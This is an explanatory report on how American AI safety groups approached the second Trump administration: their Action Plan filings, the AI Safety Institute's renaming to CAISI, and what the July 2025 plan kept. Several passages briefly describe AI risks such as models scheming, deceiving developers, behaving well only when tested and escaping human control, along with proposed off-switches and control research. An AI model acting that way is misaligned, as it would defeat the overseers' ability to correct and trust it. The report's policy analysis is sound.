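# How AI safety advocates have dealt with the second Trump administration

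## The advocates, the administration and the choice in January 2025

AI safety advocates are nonprofits, researchers and campaigners who want government policy to reduce the risk of severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In the United States they made some progress under President Joe Biden, who signed an executive order on the safe development of AI in October 2023. Donald Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, and three days later made American "dominance" in AI the aim of federal policy. Advocates have since had to decide, usually one issue at a time, whether to work within the new administration's priorities or fight them, and they have often disagreed.

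### What the advocates fear and want

AI safety advocates worry mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Someone could use such a model to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A model could also pursue goals that its makers never intended and cannot correct. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. People still disagree widely, even among advocates, about how likely any of these harms are.

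Many people who want AI regulated are not AI safety advocates. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) sorts American AI politics into six groups. In Gage's account, the safety faction holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that the leading developers need binding rules now, and that both parties must take responsibility for the issue. "AI populists" think the problem is who controls the technology. A "Tech Right" of venture capitalists and their allies opposes both groups, arguing that regulation entrenches big companies and helps China. A populist and a safety advocate can support the same bill for different reasons, which makes it hard to say whose argument won when the bill passes.

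Four terms come up in nearly every dispute. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can talk a novice through making a pathogen. A good result is less informative than a bad one, because the tester may have failed to draw out an ability the model has. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. Developers train models rather than writing their rules by hand, so they cannot look up a model's reasons. Advocates hope interpretability will let them identify models that behave well only when tested.

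Preemption means that federal law overrides or bars state law on the same subject. It mattered in 2025 because Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, and the states were the most likely to pass one. Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods or technology to foreign countries or people. Since October 2022 the United States had used them to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China.

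### The groups

Some advocates mainly write research and proposals for officials. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) focuses on chips and the security of frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) studies legal questions, such as who is liable for harm and what powers agencies already have. The Institute for Progress (IFP) is only loosely a safety advocate. It works more broadly to speed up science and industry through changes to immigration, research funding and building permits, and AI risk is one part of that work. That broader focus probably gave it an easier start with a growth-minded White House than a group with "safety" in its name could expect.

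Others lobby for particular bills. US tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do, so the Center for AI Safety has a separate arm for it, the CAIS Action Fund. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson led in 2025, lobbies in Washington on everyday harms from AI as well as catastrophic ones. Encode, which began in 2020 as a student movement, and the CAIS Action Fund both sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in September 2024. So these groups had already faced opposition from Democrats, and lost their biggest fight, when Trump returned to office in January 2025.

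A few groups want some AI development to stop. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, though it also supports more ordinary regulation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent two decades on technical research before turning to public persuasion, and it now wants governments to agree internationally to halt the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). ControlAI, a younger group from London, urges lawmakers to ban the building of superintelligence.

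Anthropic differs from all of these because it builds the technology. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and it sells access to Claude, a leading family of frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns about catastrophic risk in terms that many nonprofits would accept. The company also has money they lack, and it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in a pro-safety political network, according to Gage. But any rule that Anthropic supports would also bind its competitors, and limits on chip sales to China would hold back Chinese rivals. Officials have accused the company of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it covers. Whether or not that charge is fair, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, so the nonprofits' claims have to be judged separately from its own. Gage counts the company's money as part of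 the safety faction, which is reasonable for tracking donations but misleading for most other purposes.

### The reversal

Biden's Executive Order 14110 had used emergency industrial powers to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it with a single line in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), a list of 78 orders and memoranda. In the document's opening statement of purpose, Trump discusses diversity programmes, the border and climate policy but does not mention AI.

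The reasoning arrived on January 23 with Executive Order 14179, in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). People often credit this order with the revocation, but its text already refers to Biden's order as revoked. What Trump added was a goal and a process. The goal is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The process had two main parts:

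- Three White House officials had 180 days to write an AI Action Plan that would serve the goal.
- The same three were to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind, where the law allowed, whatever stood in the way.

The second instruction was the immediate danger for advocates. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models, had grown out of the Biden policy, and nothing in the new order protected it. The word "safe" appears in the new order only once, in the title of Biden's order. But Trump had listed national security among the new policy's purposes, which gave advocates a basis for argument.

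Vice President JD Vance was blunter at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, telling the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). His best-known line, which The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* highlighted, was "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the four priorities he announced: keeping American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and growth that favours workers.

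In the speech, Vance argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents, and promised laws that would keep "big tech, little tech" and everyone else on a level playing field. On that view, asking for regulation is enough to make a company suspect. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) presents the speech as aimed at Europe, and the laws Vance criticised by name included the European Union's Digital Services Act, on online content, and its privacy law, the GDPR. Neither has much to do with testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. An advocate could conclude either that Vance had dismissed AI safety altogether or that he had dismissed only the term and a set of European rules.

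Amodei, for his part, called the summit a missed opportunity.

### Who decides

Trump assigned the Action Plan to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, along with his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (the science office) collected public comments. The Commerce Department was not named to help write the plan, but it runs two of the things advocates care about most, chip export licensing and the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

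In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of artificial intelligence (Morales, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and by November the testing body had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If that arrangement lasts, Commerce will have less independence over testing than the organisation chart suggests.

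The special adviser was David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump chose as "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). For the first year, he was the official advocates most needed to persuade or bypass. *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) sums up that year's approach to the industry as "let them cook".

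Accounts conflict on whether Sacks has remained AI and crypto czar since March 2026. He was a special government employee, a status that allows 130 days of service, and he had spread those days out, according to Mitchell's *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). On March 26 he said in a television interview that his time was up and that he would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), Reuters reported. An administration official confirmed to Mitchell that he was no longer czar. But Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* quotes a senior White House adviser as saying he would keep the czar's duties. Part of the confusion may come from how Trump set up the council. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on its launch lists the AI and crypto czar as one of the two co-chairs, so becoming co-chair could look like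 remaining czar.

Later descriptions of Sacks's role also vary. In September 2026 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* called him the "top Trump adviser on AI", while a photo caption with McQue (2026), *The AI safety debate is confusing*, still called him czar. A week later Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*, called him the "former AI czar". Most of the evidence suggests that Sacks gave up the czar's post in March 2026 but kept his influence with the president. He lost formal authority over policy, because PCAST only makes recommendations. His views did not soften, and he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

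By the end of 2026, advocates who had built their plans around Sacks in 2025 were dealing with a rather different set of people. According to the Institute for Family Studies, reports in May 2026 described the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as pushing for guardrails. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force answers to Trump and Wiles and is supposed to consult public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Sacks has a seat on it, as do the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries. It has 120 days to report, according to Ruberry, which gives it until early February 2027.

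### Accommodation and opposition

Accommodation here means seeking influence by working within the administration's goals, language and processes. Opposition means trying to block or reverse the administration's policy through Congress, states, courts, public campaigns or elections.

In early 2025 the argument for accommodation was fairly modest. Advocates who urged others to send in comments on the Action Plan conceded that an administration intent on less oversight might well ignore them. But commenting took little effort, the science office had itself asked about explainability, risk management and safety standards, and advocates could honestly present many proposals as support for American leadership. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a more ambitious attempt that March in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt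 and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper presented advanced AI as a national security problem, to be handled with deterrence and with controls on who gets the chips. This approach is appealing because safety and national security goals do overlap. A government that wants to beat China does not want China to steal its best models, and a military does not want models that fail unpredictably.

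Opponents objected to the goal of dominance itself. They argued that if nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, being first to build one is not a victory, and pursuing dominance adds to the danger however many safety clauses the policy contains. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, argued along these lines in the essay *Keep the Future Human*, also from March 2025, and wanted governments to prevent the development of superhuman general AI altogether. A more practical argument, which did not require going that far, was that states could still legislate with Biden's order gone. Encode was soon backing a new bill in California.

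Each side had a fair complaint about the other. Talk of winning a race can strengthen the case for racing, and officials can adopt the competitive parts of a proposal and ignore the safety parts. Advocates who are openly hostile lose access to the administration and risk confirming a suspicion among Republicans that AI safety is a Democratic cause.

Much of the disagreement is over what the administration objected to. If it objected to the vocabulary and the European rules associated with it, rewording proposals could get real safety measures adopted. If it objected to any constraint on developers, rewording would win only measures it already wanted for other reasons. The evidence from early 2025 was compatible with both. Results are also hard to judge, because an advocate who asks for something in the government's own terms and gets it can't easily show that the request made a difference.

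Few groups had to make a permanent choice. IFP offered ideas for the Action Plan and later argued against selling advanced chips to China. ARI took part in the consultation on the plan and also campaigned against preemption. The two terms therefore describe what a group does on a particular issue, and the same staff may do both in the same week.

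## What advocates asked for in the AI Action Plan

On February 6, 2025, two weeks after Trump ordered an AI Action Plan, the government asked the public what should go into it. Most of the main safety groups replied by the March deadline. Their filings are the best early record of how each group approached the new administration, because the groups all wrote to the same officials about the same plan, and the government published what they sent.

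### The request and the replies

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) asked the public for advice before the policy was settled. Each person or organisation could submit one response of up to 15 pages by March 15. The listed topics included explainability, risks, safety standards and export controls, so advocates could raise nearly any proposal within its scope. But the stated purpose was to find actions that would sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" off private companies, and the request gave Biden's order as an example of such a burden.

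Commenters had little leverage because the plan would be a strategy, not a regulation. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agency proposing a binding rule must by law consider public comments before issuing the final version. For the plan, officials had only promised to consider them. Respondents also had to let the government reuse their words without attribution, so an advocate whose sentence appeared in the plan would have no citation to show it.

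In late April the government published 10,068 responses, many of them hostile. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the federal office that handled them had already removed duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request. In the White House announcement, Kratsios said the number of responses reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI.

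IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) analyses the responses submitted for the AI Action Plan. Individuals sent 9,313 of them, or 93%. About 95% of these concerned AI and copyright, often its effect on artists, and more than 90% were very short and negative in tone, with no substantive proposal. IFP then identified 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain policy ideas, and drew 4,784 recommendations from them. Of these, 1,129 concerned infrastructure, 605 evidence of AI's risks and 194 export controls, though one recommendation could fall under several topics.

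The 605 recommendations, about one in eight of the total, are the closest thing in the data to a safety agenda. They include standard tests for dangerous abilities, incident reporting, interpretability research and funding for a hub of government experts such as the AI Safety Institute. IFP found that frontier model developers tended to avoid the topic.

### What an AI count can miss

IFP used AI to extract the recommendations. It clustered them into 20 topics, tagged each recommendation, recorded which agency it addressed, and grouped those that called for nearly the same action. This made ten thousand documents searchable within days, but the numbers have to be interpreted carefully.

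IFP's announcement gives no error rate. In a similar task, Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the sources cited in comments on other federal AI consultations, and checked the results against about 100 hand-annotated comments. Their model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on the type, and nearly a fifth of what it returned was wrong. Citations are easier to recognise than recommendations, so IFP's error rate could well be higher.

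Grouping also hides two of the main disagreements in this field: whether companies should test their own models and whether they should have to report problems. One of IFP's clusters covers testing by developers "and/or" outside auditors, and another covers proposals for "requiring/allowing" companies to disclose security breaches. A count also gives a request to hire more export officers the same weight as a request to stop building superintelligence. The database records requests without the reasons for them, so a reader could easily miss that one group wanted model testing because it feared human extinction.

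The count of 4,784 recommendations excludes those made by individuals. One individual, Davis (2025), told the science office that many worries about misuse of existing AI were overblown, but that people faced a serious risk of losing control of much more powerful systems. This position is coherent and quite different from what most of the organisations wrote.

Some evidence suggests that language models lean towards certain kinds of commenter. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of federal rulemaking, found that models asked how a rule should change mostly reproduced points made by government and industry commenters, and rarely those made by advocates, unions or individuals. The models in that study wrote comments, while IFP's task was to read them, so the result is only a reason for caution.

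### The filings compared

Two groups asked the government outright to stop some AI development. In FLI's filing, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Van Beek (2025) asked for a moratorium on future systems that might escape human control, including those able to improve or copy themselves. Van Beek also wanted every advanced system to have a mandatory off-switch that automatically halts it when it behaves dangerously and that only a person can reset. The most capable systems would also need a dead-man's switch, which stops the system unless someone keeps renewing permission for it to run. A moratorium would need a test to identify systems that might escape control, but Van Beek did not propose one.

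ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) has the most detailed machinery. ControlAI wanted Congress to turn the AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator, led by commissioners from both parties, that would issue three kinds of licence:

- A training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train.
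- A compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 such operations per second.
- An application licence for products built on a licensed model.

A data centre at the second threshold would take about three years to reach the first, so the compute licence would cover sites far smaller than those that train frontier models. The regulator would also enforce outright bans, including on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and on AI systems that develop other AI systems. A safety board could order a dangerous model shut down.

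MIRI asked for less than its reputation might suggest. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a summary of its filing, said that AI poses existential risks to humanity. The summary discussed expanding the government's capacity, maintaining American technological leadership, coordinating with China and restricting the spread of dangerous AI, but did not mention a halt. MIRI argued that its recommendations would strengthen American policy regardless of one's view of the extinction risk. Two months later it published the report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

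The other groups asked for testing, research, information and controls on chips, but not for limits on American AI development. They differed mainly over how much the government should require.

**Testing.** The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington nonprofit, made third-party national security audits its first priority in its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025). Anthropic wanted the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute and, if there was evidence of critical national security risks, to require developers to test for them, according to *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School study of the comments. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) preferred voluntary testing through a single federal contact. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) said the government could restructure, rehouse or replace the AI Safety Institute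 as long as somebody did its work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) wanted to strengthen the AI Safety Institute and to require leading-model developers with government contracts to show that they had safeguards against helping to make weapons of mass destruction.

The exception is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which suggested in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* that the government might refocus the AI Safety Institute on enforcing export controls. If officials had agreed, the main federal team for testing frontier models might have been pursuing chip smugglers instead, nearly the opposite of what the other groups wanted for it.

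**Interpretability.** IFP (2025), in its own filing, proposed an interpretability research effort comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project. It argued that companies were spending heavily on what models can do and much less on understanding them, and that the military had its own reasons to want reliable systems. It suggested funding the work with prizes and promises to buy successful techniques, perhaps through defence agencies. IAPS proposed research centres at the national laboratories that would study explainability, among other subjects, and CAIP wanted the National Science Foundation to speed up its existing explainability research. ControlAI complained that nobody knows how to understand general AI, but it requested no research on the problem, which is consistent with its position that nobody should build such a system in the meantime.

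**Incident reporting.** FLI asked for mandatory reports of critical security incidents within 72 hours. ARI asked for a voluntary, confidential reporting channel and protection for whistleblowers who report dangerous activity, even when it is not clearly illegal. CAIP wanted the government to collect data on cyber incidents by treating frontier AI as essential infrastructure. IAPS proposed extending the public databases of software flaws to cover flaws in AI systems.

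**Export controls** had the broadest support among the safety groups, although they made up only about 4% of the recommendations IFP counted. IAPS and IFP both asked for controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under the existing limits. IFP explained that the H20 was worse than the restricted H100 for initial training but about 20% faster at running a finished model, and that newer models do much of their computation at that stage. It also pointed out that firms in many countries could import up to 1,700 advanced chips without a licence, so a smuggler with 60 shell companies could assemble about 100,000. It proposed a lower limit in suspected smuggling hubs, with exceptions for chips that can report their location.

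The groups differed more on other parts of export policy. ARI wanted to keep and strengthen Biden's AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 rule that limited chip sales to most of the world, while IAPS wanted to revise it. The CAIS Action Fund wanted mandatory location checks for advanced chips. FLI wanted export controls on the most dangerous models, including open-source ones, and a requirement that chips disable themselves unless their licence was renewed. IFP was open to licensing built into chips, but warned that insecure "kill switches" would erode trust in American technology. It also wanted the government to promote American open-source models, except those with dangerous abilities.

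The table below compares the main requests. The entries for MIRI, CAIP and the CAIS Action Fund come from their own published summaries, those for Anthropic from Carvão and colleagues, and those for the other groups from their filings. A dash means that the request does not appear in that source.

| Group | Testing of models | Interpretability research | Incident reporting | Export controls | Limits on development |
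|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Off-switches only | – | Mandatory, within 72 hours | On chips and the most dangerous models | Moratorium on uncontrollable systems; off-switches |
| MIRI | – | – | – | Restrictions on the spread of dangerous AI | Coordination with China |
| ControlAI | Safety requirements for a licence | – | – | Customer checks and hardware tracking | Ban on superintelligence |
| CAIP | Third-party audits | Yes | Cyber incident data | More enforcement agents | – |
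| CAIS Action Fund | – | – | General reporting by developers | Stronger, with mandatory location checks | On rivals' projects, through deterrence |
| IAPS | Voluntary, with classified tests | Yes | Tracking of AI flaws | Add the H20; fight smuggling | – |
| ARI | By the AI Safety Institute | Reliability research only | Voluntary | Keep the Diffusion Framework; cover cloud services | – |
| IFP | By a refocused institute | Large national project | – | Add the H20; conditional exceptions | – |
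| Anthropic | Required if evidence of risk emerges | – | – | Strict, with treaties against smuggling | – |

### One request in two vocabularies

Government testing of models is a good place to look at wording, because groups with very different fears asked for some version of it.

IFP wrote its proposal with national security officials in mind. It wanted the administration to give the AI Safety Institute a security mission of understanding what American and foreign models can do, predicting what that means for national security, and reporting to decision-makers. It named cyber, biological and chemical weapons as the dangers. ARI organized its whole filing under the three purposes in Trump's January order. The AI Safety Institute appears under more than one of them, first as a defence against terrorists and later as a way to make American products more reliable than Chinese ones. In the group's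 press statement, *ARI Urges Administration to Pursue Proactive AI Agenda*, MacKenzie presented the filing as support for the administration's key objectives. METR, a nonprofit that had tested GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their developers, also described its subject as catastrophic risk to "public safety and national security" in its *Response to Request for Information* (2025).

ControlAI asked for a regulator to oversee models that present "catastrophic or extinction level risks". The group compared building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) to building the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, and wrote that if companies rush ahead, "we will all be dead".

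The two proposals differ in what happens when a model does badly. Under IFP's scheme, the White House receives a report and officials decide what to do. Under ControlAI's, the developer does not get a licence. Better information is a reasonable place to start for people who mainly fear that terrorists will misuse a model. But those who think the model itself might get out of control need officials to have the power to stop it, and a request worded only for national security usually leaves that power out.

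IAPS presented concerns about loss of control as national security concerns. Its list of abilities that matter for national security included cyberattacks and weapons, along with deception, "scheming" (secretly pursuing other aims while appearing to cooperate), a model's awareness of its own situation, and the ability to automate AI research. Tests for the last four are tests for loss of control, but an official could fund them without having read an argument about extinction.

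Groups that adopted the administration's language did not always ask for less, though. FLI made one of the boldest requests, arguing that a moratorium would protect the presidency from losing power to an out-of-control AI or a rival authority. Van Beek had advised John Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, for 20 years and probably knew the audience better than most. FLI's filing also proposed a role for the White House Faith Office and called for AI free from ideological agendas. CAIP quoted a warning about a "robot rebellion" but made more modest requests, for audits, research grants and more export agents. Even ControlAI adapted its language to the administration. It proposed to call its regulator a "Security Institute" and pitched an AI treaty as "the biggest deal in human history", in which other countries would adopt American standards and pay their fair share.

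### Whether to translate

The practical argument for translating safety proposals into the administration's terms is that officials were writing a plan for American dominance and had ten thousand comments to get through. They could adopt a proposal that served that goal with few changes, but adopting one based on the risk of human extinction meant first accepting a claim that the vice president had publicly dismissed. The AI Safety Institute was vulnerable, and it was much better to save it for reasons the White House liked than to insist on the right reasons and lose it. IAPS also argued that if the government builds testing methods now, it can respond quickly when the evidence changes, even if nobody in office is worried today.

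Translating safety concerns for officials is not necessarily dishonest, since most of these groups do worry about weapons and cyberattacks as well as loss of control. MIRI said its proposals made sense regardless of the extinction risk, which let it be open about that fear without asking officials to share it.

The argument against citing only foreign adversaries and weapons is that officials who grant a request will use the reasons they were given to judge whether they have carried it out properly. They could test Chinese models, check American ones for biological knowledge, and consider the job done without asking whether an American model would deceive its own developers. They would also get trade-offs wrong. An official who thinks the worst outcome is a terrible attack may accept that risk to stay ahead of China, but might decide differently if told that the worst outcome was human extinction.

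Putting safety concerns in the government's terms can also pull a group's requests towards the government's goals. The CAIS Action Fund recommended that the United States develop offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from dangerous AI projects, and speed up domestic chip production. ARI supported faster permits for data centres, and IFP wanted special zones for computing clusters of at least five gigawatts. IFP has always favoured building things, so this was not a compromise. But a group whose main fear is a race to superintelligence gives up a lot to be heard if it helps to supply that race.

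The objection seems strong against filings that leave out loss of control entirely, but much weaker against IAPS, which kept the substance and changed the label. Other groups were also stating the concern bluntly to the same officials at the same time. Anyone at the White House who read all nine filings would have learned what advocates feared, though it is unclear whether anyone did.

### Whose comments counted

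Carvão and colleagues published the Harvard study in June 2025, a month before the plan appeared, so it cannot show whose requests were adopted. They read 45 filings closely and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model sort the full set by type of sender and by "worldview", with up to two of six labels for each comment. In an initial check, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed about 99% of the time on the type of sender and about 85% on worldview. The researchers discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague. They found that the technology industry favoured light regulation despite its internal differences, while civil society stressed trust, accountability and protection from harm. Few in the industry advocated for safety, with Anthropic the notable exception.

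Two of the researchers' choices limit what the study can show about safety advocates. Their "civil society" category covers 9,318 comments because it includes every individual as well as trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan and PepsiCo. Of the eight nonprofits compared above, only CAIP's filing was among the 45 that the researchers read closely. A bigger problem is that they told the model to label a comment a "National Security Hawk" if it stressed American leadership in international competition or the national interest, and gave export controls as an example. A second label might still have recorded the concern with safety, but the model was likely to label a well-translated safety comment as hawkish. Critics of translation expect human readers to respond in much the same way.

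*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) was more pessimistic about consultations in general. It compared consultations in Australia and Colombia with a 2024 request for comment, made under Biden, about AI models that anyone can download. It sorted respondents by how they described themselves, then examined how each government had publicised its request, what background it had provided and whether it showed any sign of using the answers. The American request drew 326 comments, 74% from individuals. In all three countries, officials did not appear responsive to the comments. The paper does not show how Trump's officials treated the Action Plan comments, but it suggests that ignoring them would not have been a new practice.

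Research on binding rules is only a little more hopeful. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, and other work finding that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence. When agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording 11% to 26% of the time, according to *DOCKET*. In their own study of 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations, Tran and colleagues found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters for a given length, while civil society groups, universities and governments cited significantly more research and law. ARI's filing, with its 40 footnotes, fits the pattern. Former environmental regulators said in a survey that they valued data and technical recommendations. That is some encouragement for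 the advocates who wrote in that style, though citing more evidence does not necessarily give them more influence.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies that compares the comments with the finished plan. It used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to see which subjects each kind of commenter discussed and which the plan covered. Individuals were most concerned with what AI would do to people's lives. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

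This comparison of topics is decent evidence that the thousands of individual comments had little effect on the plan's subject matter. It is much weaker evidence about the safety groups' influence. Most of them had also written about security, and the comparison can't distinguish their influence from industry's on a topic they shared. Trump had also set the goal of dominance before anyone commented, which would have tilted the plan towards those subjects anyway. Several requests for testing and interpretability research reappeared in the July plan, but comparing topics can't show whether the filings contributed to that.

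## What the AI Action Plan kept on evaluations and interpretability

In their March filings, several safety groups and Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, or at least its work. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute but removed "safety" from its name. The AI Action Plan, published on July 23, gave the renamed centre a long list of testing work and called for a research programme on interpretability, but its safety provisions imposed no duties on AI developers.

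### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Five days before the Department of Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute's new name, officials were planning one that kept the word "safety," and an early draft of the press release gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) instead named it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

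The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter (briefing paper) for a hearing on the plan, lists CAISI's tasks. The centre is the industry's main contact in government for AI testing. It signs voluntary agreements with companies, runs unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, and assesses American and adversaries' systems. It also works with other agencies on test methods, and with its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on guidelines and international standards.

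The institute had already done much of this. In August 2024 it signed testing agreements, also voluntary, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Lutnick mainly changed the emphasis. According to NIST's current web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and looks for backdoors in adversaries' models. Its job also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

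Lutnick did not object to checking models. A week before the announcement, he said at an awards ceremony that people want a place to ask "Is this a safe model?" and that the government was not going to regulate, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Observers disagreed about how much the new name mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission" on behalf of ARI. Carvao (2025), who had led the Harvard study of the Action Plan comments, thought the change was deliberate and marked a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The list of duties supports MacKenzie on weapons and hacking, but Carvao has the better case on loss of control. It is hard to demonstrate that a model would deceive its developers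 until it has done so, and a centre ordered to stick to demonstrable risks has a reason to avoid the question.

### The provisions

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the plan's text. The plan is a list of "recommended policy actions" for federal agencies, not a statute or regulation, and only Congress can appropriate money. None of the safety provisions includes a funding amount or a completion date.

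| Provision | Who is to act | What they are to do | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF) | Advance AI interpretability, control and robustness | Nobody |
| Hackathon | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and academics | Have academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, use control and security flaws | Nobody |
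| Evaluation guidelines | NIST, including CAISI | Publish guidance so that federal agencies can run their own evaluations | Nobody |
| Evaluation meetings | CAISI | Bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year | Nobody |
| National security evaluations | CAISI, with other agencies | Test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, in partnership with developers | Developers that agree to take part |
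| Biosecurity | The White House science office on data sharing; no agency named for the main rule | Require federally funded institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers | Institutions with federal research money, once an agency writes the rule |
| Incident response | NIST, Homeland Security, Defense and others | Add AI to response standards and playbooks; encourage sharing of AI vulnerabilities | Federal agencies, through their playbooks |

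The AI Action Plan's reasons for supporting interpretability and national security testing matter because officials will judge the results by them. On interpretability, the plan concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and most of the March filers would have agreed. But its stated concern is that the military cannot rely on an unpredictable system where lives are at stake. On national security testing, the plan argues that because America is ahead, the risks in American models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. This gives officials a reason to test those models without suggesting that any American company has done something wrong.

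The AI Action Plan lists cyberattacks, new security vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as dangers to test for. The list includes none of the tests for loss of control that IAPS had asked for. Loss of control comes up mainly in the plan's research programme, in the phrase "AI control", which safety researchers use for methods of keeping an AI system in check even if it is trying to misbehave.

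The AI Action Plan left one opening for regulators, saying they should "over time" explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. A regulator that already approves medical devices, for example, could ask for test results on an AI product, but the plan doesn't require it to.

The plan's only safety provision with a real requirement is on biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the buyer is. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that do both, and it calls for enforcement rather than "voluntary attestation". The burden would fall on universities and laboratories, whether or not anyone had used an AI model to help design the order.

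### How far the filings explain the plan

The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee has given advocates some grounds for claiming credit by describing the plan as incorporating feedback from more than 10,000 public comments. But the committee does not identify any comment that changed the plan, and most of the comments were about copyright, which the plan does not address.

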